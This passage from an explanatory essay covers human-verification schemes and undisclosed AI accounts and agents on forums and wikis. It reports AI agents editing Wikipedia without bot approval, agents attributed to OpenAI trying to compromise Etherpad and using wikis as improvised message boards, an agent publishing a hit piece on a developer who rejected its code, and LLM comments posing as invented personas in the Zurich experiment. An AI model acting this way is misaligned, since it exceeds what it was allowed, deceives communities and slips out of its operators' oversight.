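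An account's owner can also defeat the check by passing it and then renting the login to a spammer, or to someone who connects an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this if a site lets people verify an unlimited number of accounts. A limit makes accounts scarcer, which raises the rent. If an account costs $20 to rent and publishes 100 posts before the site bans it, the rent adds 20 cents to the cost of each post. A CAPTCHA solved for half a cent would add 0.005 cents. The higher cost would end much bulk link spam, but it would matter little to a company that earns $50 on each blender it sells.

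An owner who rents out an account also risks a ban, which matters to a regular member but not to someone who never uses the forum. A site can make renting harder by repeating the check periodically, but the spammer can pay the owner to complete each check, and honest members have to complete the extra checks too.

People who use a library computer or an old phone, or who have no identity papers, may be unable to verify. Adler and colleagues cite World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Others could verify but refuse, perhaps because they don't want a company to scan their eyes. From the missing verification alone, the platform can't tell either group from spammers who ignore the request.

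Selective checks keep this group small, but they may affect some people more than others. Someone who controls a computer by voice because of a disability could look more automated than someone who types. Offering several methods would help, as long as at least one requires neither recent hardware nor an official document. A forum could also let unverified members post after a moderator's approval, as many web forums did with newcomers, though this would add to moderators' already heavy workload.

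### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

People can change a leaked password but not their irises. In 2024 Spain banned World, then called Worldcoin, and Hong Kong's privacy regulator told it to stop operating, while Kenya let it resume after police dropped an investigation. Adler and colleagues argue that a credential doesn't have to use biometrics, and that issuers should keep as little information as possible. To detect duplicates, though, an issuer still has to keep something to compare newcomers with. A dishonest website could also collect passports by falsely telling users they must upload one to "renew" a credential.

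The cryptography protects anonymity better than a document check does, but it covers only the credential, so a forum can still recognise people by their browsers or internet addresses. People who fear exposure may also stay quiet even if the system works, because they can't inspect it themselves. CyberInsider reported that some Reddit users said they would leave if verification threatened their anonymity. Huffman replied that the site could have both transparency and privacy. That is plausible for a passkey but harder to promise where governments require identity checks, because users must then trust an outside company to keep the records separate.

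Governments could also abuse the power to issue credentials by denying them to critics they want to silence. Other people might then dismiss the critics' posts as the work of bots. Having several issuers reduces this risk only if the government does not control all of them.

Adler and colleagues suggest that exclusion would be less serious if credentials were optional. But they also argue that once AI agents can show they act for a trustworthy person, people will become suspicious of agents that don't. The same reasoning applies to forum members. If nine in ten members verify, readers will start to wonder whether the tenth is a person, and that member will lose some credibility by declining, even though no rule requires a credential.

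The best argument for credentials is that they would reveal much less than government ID, which platforms may demand from everyone if bots become a serious enough problem and there is no private way to check that users are people. This argument is weaker for forums that get by with an occasional passkey check, or whose members know one another well enough to notice a stranger.

Limiting accounts per person would also make moderators' mistakes harder to escape. A member wrongly banned for posting AI-written text can now open another account, even if the site's rules forbid it. With one account per credential, that member might be able to return only by appealing, usually to the same moderators.

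## Undisclosed AI accounts and AI agents

An account's owner can pass a human check and then let a program write the posts. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, AI systems wrote comments or made edits on sites that hadn't given permission. One operator was a university team that reviewed every comment before it was posted. Another was a software executive who told an agent to edit whatever it chose. The third appears to have been OpenAI, which has described similar behaviour by its agents as unintended.

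### The University of Zurich experiment

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The subreddit forbids bots and undisclosed AI-generated content. It had 3.8 million members when Ho (2025) reported on an unauthorized experiment there involving AI-generated comments. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, wrote that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025.

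In those four months the Zurich team posted 1,783 LLM-written comments, according to The Decoder. Administrata reported that the team used 34 accounts and that Reddit's spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else without telling the accounts' owner. That would leave 13, which is consistent with the 13 accounts the moderators listed as still active.

The researchers used one LLM to guess a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their Reddit history. A second LLM received those guesses along with the post and tailored its reply to them. Many comments were also written as if by an invented person. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and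 a patient who had been treated badly at a foreign hospital.

The comments earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. In a draft paper, the researchers reported success rates three to six times those of human commenters. A delta is better evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because the person had chosen to argue about a view they held. But it records only what they said in the thread, and they may have later returned to their old opinion.

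The invented identities make the comparison with human commenters harder to interpret. Someone who gives a delta to a supposed rape survivor may be responding more to the testimony than to the argument. A human commenter willing to make up a suitable life story for each thread might also have beaten the average, so the result doesn't show how much of the success came from the LLM's skill at arguing.

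#### How it came to light

In March 2025 the researchers themselves told the moderators about the experiment, a disclosure step in the study their university had approved. By then Reddit's filters had caught nearly two thirds of the accounts, but the researchers had still completed the experiment. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told members on 26 April.

The moderators asked for a public apology, for the university to advise against publication, and for a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a community. They locked the AI comments but left them up so members could see what they had been replying to. Reddit banned the remaining accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit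 users with AI-generated comments*.

The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It also told the moderators that it had no legal power to stop publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers later decided not to publish.

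#### Was the deception justified?

The researchers argued that the subject was important and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. According to Administrata, they thought that checking each comment for harm honoured "the spirit behind" the subreddit's rule.

The researchers had a reasonable point that people may read a reply differently if they know it comes from an LLM, although in the survey experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labels barely changed how persuasive AI-written arguments were. But the researchers could have told the moderators about the study and still concealed which comments were AI-written. With the moderators' agreement, they could have announced that some comments over the coming months would come from an AI.

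The moderators said they would have refused the Zurich experiment, but that is a poor reason for not asking them, since a request for consent is meaningless if the answer can't be no. One of them told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the subreddit was happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit's discussions, which involved no unwitting participants. Such a test is less realistic because nobody in it defends a view to a stranger in real time, so science would have lost something if the moderators had refused the Zurich design.

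The review for harm is the weakest part of the defence. The reviewers approved an invented first-person account of statutory rape, so they evidently had a narrower idea of harm than members did. The ethics approval doesn't help much either because, according to the moderators, the commission had authorised arguments based on people's values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

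Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the subreddit as well as its individual members, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called the experiment unethical but defended experiments that researchers conduct openly. If only marketers and AI companies ran persuasion tests, everyone else would learn very little about those tests.

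### TomWikiAssist

Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, told an AI agent to contribute to Wikipedia articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Under the name TomWikiAssist, the agent wrote articles on subjects including Long Bets, a site for wagers on the future, and Constitutional AI, a method of training models. It told editors that it had picked the subjects itself and that no person had reviewed the individual edits.

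Wikipedia volunteers accepted some of the agent's changes at first. Around 6 March 2026, they thought an LLM had probably written one of its articles, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. ForkLog reports that SecretSpectre, the editor who first noticed the account, asked about it, and the agent immediately answered that it was an AI. The agent also acknowledged that nobody had applied for approval to run it as a bot, and described going ahead as a plausible interpretation of the rules.

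Ilyas Lebleu, the founder of the volunteer project on AI text, then blocked it. Gizmodo reported that the block was for unapproved bot scripts. The English Wikipedia had not yet banned LLM-written article text, which it did on 20 March, so editors relied on a bot approval rule nearly as old as the encyclopedia's first bots. They didn't have to show that the articles were bad. A post on the agent's blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, said in protest that the edits had cited verifiable sources, but bots need approval however good their sources are. Another post there acknowledged that the block was in line with policy.

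Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that some editors had also tried a piece of text designed to make the agent stop, which the agent called uncivil. The article also summarises a Nieman Lab interview in which Jacobs said that he didn't see what the fuss was about and that Wikipedia's community was burying its head in the sand. He may be right that more agents are coming, but the approval process exists for such arguments, and he could have made his in an application before the agent's first edit.

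Editors identified TomWikiAssist easily because it answered truthfully when they asked. They had less evidence about HermeneuticMind, an account they reported on 19 March for making LLM-generated edits to a range of articles. The Wikipedian called it a second suspected agent. It ignored warnings, went quiet and was blocked. The account never admitted to being an agent, but the block was probably right even if a person had been pasting in the text, because the edits and the ignored warnings were sufficient grounds.

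The AI agent TomWikiAssist gave its operator's full name without being asked. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, but it isn't clear who has broken that rule when an agent names its own operator. Editors need to know who runs a bot, but an agent's claim is weak evidence because an LLM can make up a name. Acting on it could get a stranger blamed.

### The agents on Wikimedia's sites

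The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published a statement on 5 October 2026 about activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, said her team started looking for such activity after reports of OpenAI agents misusing other sites, according to Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026). The foundation attributes all the activity in the table below to OpenAI's agents. The right-hand column gives its further inferences, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

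| What the foundation found | What it inferred |
|---|---|
| Edits to its wikis, almost all of them tests in "sandbox" areas that general readers don't see | None stated about their purpose |
| A few changes to the settings of a citation tool | The agents probably meant to use the tool to fetch data from other sites |
| Failed attempts to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool | The agents wanted to use it for the same purpose |
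| Notes that agents had left about their tasks | OpenAI probably ran these agents too, but they weren't coordinating through the notes |
| Millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service | The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May |

The foundation published a list of the edits, so outsiders can check what the accounts changed, though they can't easily check who ran the accounts. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

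Half of outside queries timed out during the outage, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to the incident record cited in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Heavy traffic around the time of an outage doesn't prove that the traffic caused it, and the foundation wrote only that it may have contributed.

OpenAI didn't answer The Record, one of the first outlets to report the statement. It then told Reuters that it appreciated the foundation's "detailed findings" and was working with it to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Two days after the statement, OpenAI told the Russian state agency RIA Novosti that its ongoing investigation had not established any effect on the service in May (*OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов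 са сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026). Neither reported reply disputed that the agents were OpenAI's or confirmed the individual edits.

An earlier admission by OpenAI makes the attribution more plausible. Reuters had reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a communally edited German site. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The admission shows that its agents had done something similar elsewhere, but not that they made the edits on the foundation's list.

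The foundation pointed out that Wikipedia allows bots whose operators disclose them and get approval, and that nobody had sought approval for these. The approval system depends on an operator who has decided to edit Wikipedia and can describe the task in advance. Jacobs had decided to edit Wikipedia, even if he didn't choose the articles. If OpenAI gave its agents an unrelated job and they ended up editing a wiki while doing it, no one at the company would have known to seek approval.

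Rules about content don't help either, because a test edit in a sandbox doesn't misinform readers and a changed setting in a citation tool isn't article text. The agents seem to have used the wiki as a tool. The foundation needed a way to recognise them, and Deckelmann asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how those systems use their services.

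### Personal agents on ordinary accounts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can act through accounts that their users connect. Suppose the gardener from the first section has posted on a tomato forum for nine years and tells an agent to keep up with the threads there. The agent reads a question about blight, writes an answer and posts it under the gardener's name. The account belongs to a person who wrote its earlier posts, but a program chose this thread and wrote the reply.

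The agent is a bot under the definition used here whenever it posts a reply without the gardener deciding on that particular reply. The account isn't an automated account, though, because the gardener still writes most of what appears on it. If the agent waits for the gardener to approve each draft, a person has decided and no bot is involved, but the text is still AI-written. A gardener who approves forty drafts without reading them has barely decided on any of them.

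Most current rules on automation predate AI agents that post from someone's personal account, and the results of applying them to such an agent are quite different from rule to rule.

| Site | Relevant rule | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | No automation of personal accounts | Forbidden, even for a single message |
| X | No automation outside the API, and AI replies need X's written approval | Forbidden if the agent works through a browser or replies without approval |
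| English Wikipedia | A bot needs its own account and approval for each task | Forbidden on the gardener's account, and an LLM may not write article text anyway |
| Hacker News | No generated comments | Forbidden, whether or not the user approves each one |
| Reddit | Operators should register automation and preferably give it a separate account | Unclear for an occasional reply, and a subreddit may forbid the text |

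Reddit's position is the least settled, because an [App] label on the gardener's account would mislabel the gardener's own posts, and leaving the label off would hide that an agent wrote the reply. A separate account for the agent would solve this, but people connect an agent to their own account so that it can act for them there.

An agent that posts twice a week from an old account on its owner's usual device shows only faint signs of the automation that platforms look for. The owner could also pass any check that a person is present.

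A label on the individual post would describe the situation better. The agent's provider is in the best position to supply it, since the provider can tell from its own software when the agent is acting, and the forum doesn't have that information. An agent could attach a cryptographic signature to each request, and the forum could then mark the post, hold it for a moderator or refuse it. This is close to what Deckelmann asked for. Signatures would work only for providers that cooperate, and someone running an agent on open software could leave the signature out.

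European law supports a similar conclusion. Someone who asks about blight and gets an answer from a gardener's personal agent is arguably interacting directly with an AI system. If so, the AI Act would require OpenAI or Meta, not the gardener, to make that clear.

Many subscribers who connect a forum account to an agent will never have read the forum's rules on bots. The agent's provider could check those rules and have the agent refuse to post where automation is forbidden, or at least warn the subscriber first.

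### Moltbook, where people are the intruders

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, looks much like Reddit, but its posts are supposed to come from AI agents, and people may only read them. Users therefore have no reason to object to an undisclosed AI account there, and an impostor is a person who passes off their own post as an agent's.

This mattered almost immediately, because some of the posts that made the site famous appeared to show agents plotting in private or discussing their own consciousness. A person could have written such a post, or told an agent what to write. In February, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz had also found a security flaw that would have let outsiders post as any agent on the site.

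The checks that forums use on people would not help Moltbook. It could set a puzzle that an LLM solves in a second and a person can't, but a human impostor could have an LLM solve it and then post their own words. Even when an LLM writes the post, it might follow its owner's instructions so closely that calling the post the agent's own would be misleading. Zurich's reviewers and the people directing Moltbook agents are in similar positions, because a person and a program both contribute to the post but readers are told about only one of them.

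Moltbook has been stricter about responsibility than most forums for people. When it opened, an owner had to claim an agent by posting a code from an account on X, which tied the agent to a person. Meta bought the site in March, and the terms Moltbook published that month make owners solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do and give agents no legal standing as users.

### Who answers for what an agent posts

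Moltbook's rule is a sensible starting point, and Wikipedia's bot policy works similarly. Jacobs never chose an article for TomWikiAssist, but he told it to edit Wikipedia, so he should have expected its edits. He could also have required it to show him each edit first.

That second reason still applies when the operator didn't expect the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains part of the Matplotlib software library, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent later posted an apology. Even if the operator never wanted the attack, they could have prevented it by requiring approval before the agent published anything, while Shambaugh could have done nothing to prevent it.

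A site can act against an account whose operator is unknown, as Wikipedia's editors did with HermeneuticMind. But it can't make that operator repair the damage, so volunteers have to check the edits and undo the bad ones. It also can't tell whether the next suspicious account belongs to the same person.

OpenAI is easy to find, but it holds the records of what its agents did, while a site has only its own logs. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Wikimedia Foundation, which is funded largely by donations, had to do its own investigation first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the German incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured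 them.

A duty to notify affected sites promptly would address this better than a duty to label. Laws that depend on intent, such as California's bot law, wouldn't cover these cases, since nobody seems to have meant the agents to edit a wiki. At a Senate hearing shortly before the foundation's statement, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Liability would give the companies a reason to prevent damage, but a site would still have to prove that an agent caused it. The foundation would struggle to prove that for the May outage with the evidence made public so far.

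The user and the provider share control of a personal agent. For example, a gardener chooses to connect an account, while the provider decides what the agent can do there and when it asks for permission first. If the agent posts the gardener's home address while trying to arrange a seed swap, most of the fault is probably the provider's.

A moderator can't investigate any of this. The claim "my agent did it" is almost impossible to check, and a forum that accepted it as an excuse would soon hear it from spammers. So communities will probably have to hold the account's owner responsible for every post, whether a person or an agent wrote it. They can still be lenient about the penalty. For a first offence, removing the post and telling the gardener to disconnect the agent would protect the forum as well as a ban would, and the forum would keep a member of nine years.
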